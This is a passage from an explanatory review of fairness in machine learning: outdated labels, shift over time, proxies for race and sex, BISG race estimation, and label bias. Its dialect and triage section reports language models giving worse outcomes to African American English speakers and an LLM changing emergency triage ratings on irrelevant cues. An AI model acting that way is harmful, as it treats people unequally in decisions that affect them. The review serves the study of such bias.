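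The $50,000 threshold causes more trouble than the age of the records alone. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicted that no woman earned more than $50,000 would be right about 89 per cent of women. Ding and colleagues found that a standard model was 85 per cent accurate overall, 91.4 per cent for Black people and 92.7 per cent for women. Anyone who judged fairness by accuracy would conclude that the model favoured the groups with lower incomes.

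To see how much the threshold mattered, the researchers traced the original survey, recovered people's actual incomes and repeated common fairness experiments with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. The results changed a great deal. Enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so the usual $50,000 benchmark understates the loss of accuracy at a more typical income. At high thresholds, there were too few positive labels to meaningfully compare methods for achieving equal opportunity.

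A fixed sum also means something different as wages and prices rise. Ding and colleagues built several replacement datasets from newer surveys, one of which keeps the $50,000 threshold to allow comparison. About 37 per cent of people in its 2018 data earn more than that, against 24 per cent in the 1994 data, though the two datasets select people somewhat differently. A lender that kept an old income threshold in its label would likewise be predicting an outcome that a larger share of people reach each year.

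Newer data did not make the models fairer. In the 1994 data, a model correctly classified 58.0 per cent of white high earners and 46.5 per cent of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. With 1.6 million records from 2018, both rates were higher, but the gap was 14.8 points. Some errors remain however recent the data are, because incomes are still unequal and the features don't determine anyone's income exactly.

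Ding and colleagues also found evidence that fairness does not always decay quickly. When they trained a model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly but the demographic parity gap hardly changed. Demographic parity is insensitive to changes in the link between features and income, but they report similar results for other fairness criteria. The gaps changed far more when a model trained in one state was used in another than they did over the four years.

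### Testing on a later year

Most experiments split a dataset at random into training and test records, so both parts come from the same years, which hides the effect of time. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, compared a random split with a split by date, using public data on Bristol, England. Their models predicted the number of crimes per 1,000 residents in each ward. For the split by date, they trained the models on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2022.

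Between 2016 and 2022, 57.63 per cent of the features changed significantly. The government changed the rules for free school meals in 2018, so the share of pupils eligible for them may no longer indicate the same level of poverty. Covid lockdowns temporarily reduced crime. Figures on race and religion come from a census held only every ten years, so they lag behind changes in a ward's population.

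Most of the models predicted crime well overall under either split, but their errors were larger in some kinds of ward, such as those with more Chinese residents. Bo and colleagues tried four standard remedies on four types of model and four population groups, for a total of 64 combinations under each split. They counted a remedy as effective if it reduced the gap in errors by more than a quarter. Six combinations were effective under the random split and three under the split by date. Some combinations made the gap much larger. For example, adding noise to the training records of a neural network raised the gap for wards with more Chinese residents from 13.2 to 24.4 crimes per 1,000 people in the test on 2022 data.

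The difference between three and six is too small to prove that time was the cause, and the study covers only one city. The stronger finding is that the remedies rarely worked under either split. A developer who wants to know whether a remedy will last should still test it on data from after the training period, because people will use the model on later data too.

### What to check when updating a model

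Updating a model whose training data are out of date can improve its average performance but harm a small group. Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone, and the true risk has fallen to 8 per cent for men but is still 10 per cent for women. If 91 per cent of patients are men, recalibrating the model on all patients together lowers every prediction to about 8.2 per cent. That is nearly right for men but too low for women, whose predictions were correct before the update.

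A hospital should therefore track each group's results using recent outcomes rather than features alone. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) combines changes in individual features into a single warning score, and acknowledges that this can miss a change in how outcomes relate to the features. Its framework does not distinguish between groups. However, outcomes take 30 days to arrive for a surgical model, and a year for a lender that defines repayment as twelve months of on-time payments. In the meantime, a known event such as a rule change, a new test or a sharp movement in prices is a good reason to check again. Liu recommends timing audits by sharp market movements instead of by the calendar.

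Before replacing a model, developers should run the old and new versions on the same recent records, which neither was trained on, and compare the results by group. Ceross and Zhu (2026) test the reliability of such comparisons in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. In their simulations, 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated with one common method contained the true change in the gap between groups 92.2 per cent of the time, while those calculated with another did so only 84.55 per cent of the time. Ceross and Zhu recommend stating in advance how large a change would matter, and reporting each group's performance as well as the gap. Reporting both would have shown that the pneumonia model's gap shrank because its predictions for men got worse.

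The comparison should also cover groups defined by which data are available for them. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines an update that added laboratory results to a hospital model that raises alerts for the 20 per cent of patients with the highest scores. Patients with laboratory results moved up the list and displaced others. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, the share the model flagged was 72 to 80 per cent lower in every racial group than with a version that was retrained but not given the new data. For those on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, it fell from 6.3 to 0.7 per cent. Unlike changes to the model, changing how the hospital drew up the alert list largely solved the problem.

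Developers must also decide how much old data to keep, which they can do only if someone has noted when each record was collected. Discarding everything more than two years old makes the data more current but may leave too few records from a small group for training or testing. Developers could keep that group's older records if a test on recent ones shows that this helps.

Some hospitals can't update a model because they license it from a company that forbids local changes. Davis and colleagues (2022) suggest that small hospitals might pool their data to monitor such models, and say there is still no agreement on when to pause a model that has become unfair. A hospital can at least decide before deployment how large a gap it will tolerate, who has the authority to switch the model off, and what staff will use instead.

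## How can a model pick up race or sex from data that leave them out?

A lender with plentiful, correct and recent records can still train a model that treats people differently by race or sex, because proxies for these attributes remain in the data after the lender deletes the race and sex columns. Researchers call this redundant encoding. Sometimes a single feature is enough to infer the attribute. In the Adult census records, for example, virtually everyone whose place in the household is "husband" is male. More often, the model combines many features that are each weakly related to the attribute, such as the sites in a person's browsing history.

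### How weak clues add up

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 per cent of group A but only 40 per cent of group B shop at a certain supermarket. Guessing someone's group from this clue alone is right 60 per cent of the time. If a file contains 25 clues of the same strength, unrelated to one another within each group, guessing the group that most of them point to is right 85 per cent of the time. With 101 clues, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. Real clues overlap (people tend to shop near where they live), so each one adds less.

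Two features can also reveal together what neither reveals alone. Take 100 invented applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rents, applied at a branch | 40 | 5 |
| Rents, applied online | 10 | 50 |
| Owns, applied at a branch | 10 | 40 |
| Owns, applied online | 40 | 5 |

Of the renters, 50 are in group A and 55 are in group B, so guessing an applicant's group from housing alone is right for 105 of the 200 applicants, barely better than a coin toss. Guessing from how they applied is equally inaccurate. But using both facts, and guessing group A for renters who applied at a branch and owners who applied online, and group B for everyone else, is right for 170 applicants, or 85 per cent.

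In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Nirek Sharma (2026) borrows two terms from Hilde Weerts and colleagues. A simple proxy is a single feature that reveals a person's race or sex, and a complex proxy is a set of features that reveals it jointly. A lender that reviews its features one at a time can find simple proxies but not complex ones.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give an example from a standard set of German credit records, where every applicant who was single and wanted a car loan was a man. This is a quirk of the dataset, since single women do borrow to buy cars, but a model trained on these records could still rely on it. Sonna and Grastien prove that wherever the data contain such a rule, one can build two models, one that uses sex and one that doesn't, that make the same decision about every applicant who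 fits the rule. Checking whether a model has a column for sex therefore can't settle whether it discriminates by sex.

### Surnames and addresses

American regulators have used redundant encoding on purpose. The law generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, except for mortgages, so officials checking car loans for discrimination have no record of applicants' race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, explains in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) how it estimated applicants' race from surname and address. The method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

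BISG starts with a census list of 151,671 surnames, which covers about 90 per cent of the population. Of people called Smith, 73 per cent describe themselves as white and not Hispanic, so any Smith starts with a 73 per cent probability of being white. BISG then looks up the small census area where the person lives and works out what share of each racial group's national population lives there. If *r* is a racial group, *s* the surname and *g* the area, then

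P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*),

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose, to keep things simple, that all other Smiths are Black, and that an area is home to ten times as large a share of the country's Black adults as of its white adults. The probability that a Smith who lives there is white falls to 0.73 × 1 / (0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 10), or 21 per cent.

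According to the CFPB, earlier research found that surname and address together predict race more accurately than either alone. A model that receives both has the information needed to make the same estimate, and it can learn the pattern from its training data without being given the formula.

### Vital signs and medical images

Features that look purely physical can reveal race too. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict race from the heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level of 844 Black and 844 white intensive-care patients, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The two groups had nearly the same values, with a typical heart rate of 87 for Black patients and 84 for white patients, and a typical breathing rate of 19 for both. Yet the best model reached an AUC of 0.74, which means that, given a randomly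 chosen patient from each group, it would rate the Black patient as more likely to be Black about 74% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Much of the information came from the measuring device, a pulse oximeter. It estimates oxygen by shining light through the skin, and skin colour affects its readings. Models that used these readings reached 0.72, compared with 0.60 for models that used oxygen levels measured through a line in an artery.

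In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays alone, which radiologists generally believe they themselves cannot do. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including in tests at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Obvious explanations accounted for little of this accuracy. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, recorded diseases gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. The signal was also spread across the image, since a ninth of an X-ray usually gave predictions almost as accurate as the whole.

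Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe two later findings that explain part of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, could predict race from just a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which keeps none of the anatomy. William Lotter found that technical settings, such as the direction from which staff took the X-ray, contributed a good deal. Some of the signal that seems to come from patients' bodies therefore comes from how hospitals make images.

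Results for other kinds of image vary. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution. They predicted race less well, mostly through other characteristics that differed between the groups, and often failed at other institutions. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 25 organs. Models predicted sex with an average AUC of 0.83, excluding organs such as the prostate and uterus, and race with an average AUC of 0.66, ranging from 0.53 in the pancreas to 0.79 in the skin.

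### Whether a model uses what it could detect

All these researchers trained a model to find race or sex. Training a model to find pneumonia favors detecting race or sex only if that helps to predict the label. Chen and colleagues stress that predicting a patient's group from a slide doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses the group.

One test is to freeze a model trained only to detect disease, then train a new last layer to predict race from the model's latent representation. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) obtained an AUC of 0.86 this way in *Reading Race*, an early version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues. Sutariya and Petersen got only 0.64 on images from the same collection. They used only frontal X-rays, with one image per patient, and varied the images during training. These choices may explain some of the difference, but they also tested on a different mix of patients.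 Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 at another hospital and left diagnosis almost as accurate.

Even a high figure for how strongly a model encodes race is ambiguous. Sutariya and Petersen cite a study by Ben Glocker and colleagues in which disease models encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs. Since the photograph model was not trained on disease, the disease models probably did not learn race as an aid to diagnosis.

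A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether diagnosis becomes less accurate. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Ritvij Sharma (2026) tested six large image models on retinal photographs or chest X-rays. He deleted the parts of each latent representation that tracked age and sex, then retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model and disease.

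The fall has two possible explanations. The classifier may have treated old-looking eyes as a sign of glaucoma, which would be unfair to healthy older people. Or glaucoma may change the eye in some of the ways that ageing does, so that deleting age also deleted signs of disease. To tell these apart, he paired each sick patient with a healthy one of nearly the same age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Within the pairs, age and sex can't predict who is sick, so a classifier gains nothing from using them but can still use signs of disease.

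After the matching, deleting age and sex changed AUC by no more than 0.005, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. Before the matching, the deletion had lowered AUC by as much as 0.09 in one glaucoma collection, whose healthy patients were younger than its sick ones. The classifiers had evidently been using age and sex as shortcuts. However, that collection yielded only 79 pairs, and the study did not test race.

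The evidence that diagnostic models use race is less direct. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work by the same team, which found that models for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans use both sex and race. MIT News (2024) reported that the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance between groups. We would expect this if the models used demographic information in their diagnoses, but models that predict race well may also differ in other ways.

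### Dialect and triage notes

Language models can pick up race from the way someone writes. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models making hypothetical decisions assign worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. Nirek Sharma cites this finding and a 2026 study by Kritee Kondapally and colleagues, in which the bias grew when a model compared texts in different dialects side by side. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants against one another would be asking for that kind of comparison. Törnberg tested 19 newer models and found that they still react to dialect.

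In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Ethan Zhang (2026) of Palo Alto High School studied proxies in patient notes. Emergency departments commonly rate patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Zhang chose 32 characteristics that should not affect this rating, such as insurance, housing and how the patient travelled to hospital. ChatGPT drafted a favourable and an unfavourable sentence about each, and Zhang reviewed and revised them. He then added these sentences, one at a time, to 220 patient records and asked gpt-4o-mini for a rating.

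For three-quarters of the characteristics, the average rating differed significantly between the two versions. For some characteristics, both versions moved the rating in the same direction, so mentioning the topic mattered more than what the sentence meant. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely than Black patients with equally urgent conditions to arrive by ambulance, so the model could prioritize white patients even without using race.

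Zhang's prompts stated each patient's race and gender, so the study measures how a model reacts to proxies but can't show whether it infers race from them. Some of the sentences also contain information a nurse might reasonably consider. For example, the one about night shifts mentions frequent fatigue. The study also used gpt-4o-mini, which is a small, older model.

### Measuring proxy strength

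Analysts often start with correlation, which measures how closely a feature and group membership follow a straight line. Mutual information also captures other patterns. If *X* is the feature and *Z* the group,

I(*X*; *Z*) = Σ P(*x*, *z*) × log₂ [P(*x*, *z*) / (P(*x*) × P(*z*))].

This is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the group. When two groups are equally large, it ranges from 0 bits, if the feature is unrelated to the group, to 1 bit, if the feature fully determines the group. A third measure, sAUC, is the AUC of a classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other inputs.

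In the example of the 200 applicants, housing and the way people applied each have a correlation of only 0.05 with the group, mutual information of 0.002 bits and an AUC of 0.53. Together, they have mutual information of 0.40 bits and an sAUC of 0.86. But a classifier that only adds up a separate contribution from each feature would reach about 0.55, because almost all the information about the group is in the combination. A low sAUC may therefore mean that the classifier was too simple, not that the data are free of proxies.

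All three measures average over everyone, so a feature can score low even if it identifies a few people almost with certainty. Nirek Sharma showed this with 10,000 artificial records, in which a fifth of people belonged to a group. He built three features, each with some values at which about 83 per cent of people were members. In the first, the share of members rose steadily with the feature's value. In the second, members were concentrated in a narrow band in the middle. The third was a yes-or-no feature, with "yes" for only 1 per cent of people.

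| Feature | Correlation | Mutual information | AUC | Highest measured share of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.57 | 0.204 | 0.91 | 81% |
| Narrow band | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.52 | 78% |
| Rare value | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.51 | 74% |

The comparison slightly understates what AUC can detect. For the narrow band, Sharma ranked people by the raw value of the feature, but a classifier that learned where the band lies would reach an AUC of about 0.70. For the rare value, even the best possible classifier would reach only 0.52, because 99 per cent of people have the same value.

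Real data can produce misleading rankings too. In the Adult records, being born in the United States has higher mutual information with the category "Asian-Pacific Islander" than being born in the Philippines. Yet 95 per cent of the people born in the Philippines belong to that category, against 1 per cent of those born in the United States. Being born in the United States scores higher because it applies to most people in the dataset and makes membership in the category unlikely for all of them.

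### A test for revealing pockets

Sharma's alternative, the distributional proxy test, divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten equal slices of income or individual countries of birth. It then calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the group, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold *T*. Small regions can have high shares by chance, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of each share's confidence interval.

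The threshold depends on the size of the group. Let *π* be the group's share of all the records. Before anyone looks at the feature, the odds that a person is a member are *π*/(1 − *π*). If the values in a region are *B* times as common among members as among non-members, the odds for someone in that region are *B* times as high. Converting these odds back to a probability gives

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*).

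With *B* = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up 50 per cent of the population, 0.83 for 20 per cent and about 0.37 for 3 per cent. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would be much harder to reach for small groups. A region's values would have to be about 614 times as common among members of the 3 per cent group as among others, but only 4.75 times as common for a group that makes up 80 per cent.

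On the Adult data with *B* = 19, the test flagged "husband" for men; "wife" and work in private households for women; and birth in Haiti or Jamaica for Black people. It also flagged birth in the Dominican Republic for the small category "other race", although only 20 per cent of people born there belonged to it. A flagged value is far more common in the group than outside it, but most people with that value may still be outside the group.

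The mathematics does not determine the value of *B*. Sharma used *B* = 3 on a newer set of Californian census records, and the test flagged education because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to "some other race". At least 29 per cent of them did, just above the threshold of 28 per cent. With *B* = 19 the threshold would have been 72 per cent, and education would have passed. Sharma leaves the choice to each organisation and suggests using features that are already accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points. A lender could then end up setting the threshold just high enough to pass the features it wants to keep.

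The paper also proposes a way to alter flagged features instead of deleting them. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the technology and methods in the paper. The paper discloses these interests and acknowledges the test's main weakness, which is that it examines one feature at a time. In the example of the 200 applicants, neither group makes up more than 55 per cent of renters, owners, branch applicants or online applicants. Both features would therefore pass a test with a 95 per cent threshold, though together they reveal most people's group. The test also doesn't measure whether a model relies on a flagged feature.

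Lenders usually have to run such a test on estimated group membership, which makes proxies look weaker than they are. Suppose the estimates average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for non-members. A region where 95 per cent of people are members will then appear to contain 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 per cent, and the test would narrowly miss it. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to 86 per cent. This works only if the errors in the estimates are unrelated to the feature being tested, so it fails for postcodes when the estimates come from BISG, which uses addresses.

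### Measuring gaps with estimated race

Errors in estimated race also distort the gaps between groups, making them look larger or smaller than they are. Suppose a lender approves 320 of 400 applicants from group A (80 per cent) and 60 of 100 from group B (60 per cent), a gap of 20 points. The estimates wrongly place 20 people from each group in the other.

If these mistakes are unrelated to approval, each estimated group is a mix of the two real ones. The estimated groups' approval rates are then 79 and 64 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) prove a general version of this for the regression models that auditors commonly use, in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* ("proxy race" is race estimated in this way). The gaps can shrink even when the estimates are right about most people.

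But BISG's mistakes depend on where people live, and so do incomes. The members of group B whom BISG is likely to misclassify live in wealthy, mostly group A areas, and they are also more likely to get a loan. Suppose the lender approved 18 of the 20 misclassified people from group B, but only 10 of the 20 from group A, who live in poorer areas. The true approval rates are still 80 per cent for group A and 60 per cent for group B, but the measured rates are now 82 and 52 per cent, a gap of 30 points instead of 20.

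Both distortions occur in practice. Xin and colleagues cite studies of mortgages, for which lenders record race, in which BISG made gaps look too large, and others in which it made them look too small. In their own data on North Carolina car insurance, the errors varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and were correlated with price differences that the other variables didn't explain. Such errors can have serious consequences, because American officials relied on estimated race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

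A larger sample would not fix BISG's main errors. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) concludes that they are probably systematic, because BISG rests on a full census and has little random noise. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reports that adding up BISG's estimates for everyone in a state often gives the wrong racial make-up, and that the errors for counties are frequently larger. One cause is that BISG assumes surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, which is false when relatives live near one another.

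The usual way of calculating racial gaps from BISG assumes that race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics, which an auditor looking for racial discrimination can hardly take for granted. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the result is biased when this assumption is false.

A correction called BIRDiE instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, place and other characteristics. McCartan and Fisher report that, in a test on North Carolina's voter records, which include race, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 per cent. For loans, this assumption would fail if loan officers reacted to the name itself. It could also fail within a broad category such as "Asian", because people of Chinese,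 Indian and Filipino descent tend to have different surnames and may also have different incomes and credit histories.

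## Which of these defects does the most harm, alone and together?

A lender's files can have several defects at once: few records about group B, repayments wrongly recorded as defaults, and postcodes that reveal who belongs to the group. If a model trained on these files is unfair, its results alone won't show which defect caused the unfairness. Researchers can find out by adding one defect at a time to an existing dataset and training a new model after each change.

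### Adding defects to seven datasets

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, did this with seven datasets popular in fairness research. Five are tables: the Adult census records, COMPAS, German credit records, newer census data on employment (Folktables), and data for predicting which American communities have high rates of violent crime. The other two are a set of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a set of photographs of skin conditions.

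The researchers changed only the records of the historically disadvantaged group. They removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of its records at random, or switched 20, 80 or 100 per cent of its positive labels to negative. They made these changes in the data used for training and for choosing between versions of the model, left the test data unchanged, and ran each experiment ten times. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap in percentage points. For the five tabular datasets, the model is a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature.

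| Groups compared | No change | Group removed | 20% of positives switched | All positives switched | Proxy strength (sAUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, by marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime, by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
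| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 0.998 |
| Skin photographs, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing 80 per cent of a group's records did not significantly change any of the eight gaps. Removing the whole group significantly widened two of them, those for women in the Adult data and in the X-rays. The Adult result may come from a single feature, a person's place in the household. With every woman removed, almost no training record lists this as "wife", so the model can't learn that wives, like husbands, often live in high-earning households.

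Removing all unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap. The model recognised 37 per cent of unmarried high earners, up from 29 per cent. About 45 per cent of married people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, against 7 per cent of unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people probably gives everyone higher scores. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also reports that randomly removing records from synthetic data had no effect on fairness, except in degenerate cases.

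Wrong labels did much more damage. Switching a fifth of the positive labels significantly widened four of the eight gaps. When the researchers switched all of them in the X-ray data, the model recognised 52 per cent of disease cases in men and 3 per cent in women.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. Switching every woman's positive label to negative trains the model on data in which no woman is ill, which is more extreme than any real dataset is likely to be. The equal opportunity gap also counts missed positives, the errors that this switching produces. Removing people with the darkest skin from the skin photograph data did change another measure, the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates), from a one-point advantage for them to a three-point disadvantage.

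### Why proxies make wrong labels worse

Switching all the positive labels produced gaps of 48 points or more in the four cases where sAUC was above 0.9. In COMPAS and Folktables, where sAUC was below 0.7, the gap did not change significantly. Extending the formula for one-sided label errors can explain this difference.

Consider applicants who have the same features. Let *p* be their true probability of repaying, and let *w* be group B's share of the true repayers among them. If the files record a share *f* of group B's repayments as defaults and contain no other errors, then a share *fw* of all these applicants' repayments disappears. The model learns the probability

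*p*(1 − *fw*).

If the features identify each applicant's group perfectly, *w* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, so group B's scores fall to *p*(1 − *f*) and group A's stay at *p*. If the features carry no information about the group, *w* and the reduction are the same for everyone.

Suppose every applicant has a true repayment probability of 0.60 and 40 per cent of repayers belong to group B. The files record half of group B's repayments as defaults, and the lender approves applicants who score at least 0.5. In the middle row below, half of all repayers have features typical of group B (*w* = 0.7) and the other half have features typical of group A (*w* = 0.1).

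| What the features reveal about the group | Scores | Repayers approved in A | Repayers approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 for everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Something | 0.57 or 0.39 | 75% | 12.5% | 62.5 points |
| Everything | A: 0.60, B: 0.30 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The size of the group matters too. If group B is small and the features reveal nothing, *fw* is close to zero and group A's correct labels protect group B.

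Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, worked out the two extreme cases and tested them on skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. In eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, they switched 25 per cent of one group's positive training labels to negative and tested the models on the original labels. When a classifier's AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above that level, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group.

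Jones and colleagues also found that training on biased labels leads a model to detect the group. The more the images revealed about the sensitive attribute, the more information about it was encoded by models trained on the altered labels. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship. Wrong labels can therefore make a proxy useful to a model that would otherwise not have used it.

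*Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account of the experiments by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, describes removing the Adult features most correlated with sex, one by one. As sAUC fell from 0.93 to 0.56, switching labels had less and less effect on the gap between men and women. That doesn't prove that women were better off, because the formula predicts that part of the loss will move to men.

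### Losses that a gap does not show

The COMPAS results show how misleading the gap can be. A positive label means that a defendant was not rearrested. When all of Black defendants' positive labels were switched to negative, the share of defendants who were not rearrested that the model correctly identified fell from 68 to 7 per cent for Black defendants and from 85 to 22 per cent for white defendants. The gap still narrowed, from 17 to 15 points. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, had a gap of zero because it predicted that practically everyone would be rearrested.

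A loss that everyone shares is easier to repair than one that falls on a single group, provided someone has correct labels. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using about 192,000 mammograms that their model classified as showing dense or less dense breast tissue. They grouped the images by the machine's manufacturer, which a classifier could identify perfectly. For comparison, they also divided the images into three random groups that no classifier could tell apart. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30 per cent of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as less dense.

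They then set the model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the less dense images in a validation set (images held back for such choices). They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that had the same bias as the training data. The table shows the true positive rate for the mislabelled group, measured against correct test labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No label bias | Correct validation labels | Biased validation labels |
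|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random group | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

When the errors affected Fujifilm images, the model did worse on those images and about as well as before on the others. Correct validation labels hardly helped, because the threshold depended mostly on the much larger Hologic group. When the errors affected Hologic images or a random group, correct validation labels nearly restored the original rate. With biased validation labels, dense images that the model had correctly flagged counted as false alarms, which pushed the threshold up. The rate then fell as much in the other two random groups as in the mislabelled one.

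Stanley and colleagues tested only one error rate, and their groups were makes of machine, not groups of people. But the results suggest that a small, easily identified group fares worst, because a single threshold for everyone can't make up for errors in that group's labels.

### Is a group ever better off left out?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that even weak label bias can make it better to leave a disadvantaged group out of the training data completely. In six of eight cases, removing the group gave a smaller gap than keeping it and switching a fifth of its positive labels to negative.

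This is weak evidence for such a drastic step. In five of the six cases, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation, a measure of how much the result varied between repetitions. The exception was marital status, where removal reduced the gap by 13 points, but it reduced the gap by 7 points even without label bias. The figures are also somewhat inconsistent. For the X-rays, the gap in the main results is 6 points without women and 9 points with mislabelled women, yet in the direct comparison, leaving women out made the gap 3 points larger.

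The evidence is better for a more modest claim, that collecting more records with biased labels can widen a gap between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, studied active learning, in which a program chooses which records people should label next. In one experiment, about ten workers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not. For each tweet, the researchers trained the model on the label from the worker most biased against African American English, and treated an earlier set of labels as correct. As the program added tweets, the gap in accuracy between dialects shrank when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against the earlier labels.

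The same pattern appeared in the Adult data after the researchers simulated "true" labels that gave women and men equal rates of high income. The model seemed more accurate for women on the recorded labels but was more accurate for men on the "true" ones. A program that collects extra records for the group with lower accuracy would therefore have helped men, the wrong group. Both results have limitations. The tweet experiment deliberately relied on the most biased worker available for every tweet, which a real project would seldom do, and the Adult result depends on the simulated labels.

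### When missing records do matter

The finding that underrepresentation does little harm applies to records removed at random, but records often go missing for reasons related to the outcome. Blum and Stangl analyse the case in which only a group's positives disappear. Suppose the best possible model would approve 90 similar people in group B, of whom 60 would repay. If the files are missing 40 of the repayers but none of the defaulters, 20 repayers and 30 defaulters remain, so the most accurate model on these files refuses all 90 if it can identify the group.

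Random removal also does little harm when a model can learn what it needs from the remaining groups. This seems true of most of the seven datasets, since models trained without a group usually recognised its positives about as well as before. But Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share matters more when the model represents the group differently from others, and text in the other languages tested did not improve results for Urdu or Pashto.

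In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in training sets of NIH X-rays while keeping the total number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. Models did worse on whichever sex was absent from training. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the images, average performance on it was significantly lower than with equal shares. Models trained on equal shares did not perform significantly worse on either sex than models trained on that sex alone.

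The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. When Ceccon and colleagues removed all women from the X-ray data, the share of women's disease cases that the model detected fell from 44 to 39 per cent. This drop is small compared with the effect of switching labels, but a hospital might still consider it serious.

Balanced data do not remove every gap, however. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays from no women, half women or only women. On the NIH images, the models did better on men whatever the mix. On CheXpert, another collection of X-rays, they did better on women. When the researchers then trained models on equal numbers of men and women, a large gap appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection had supplied the training images.

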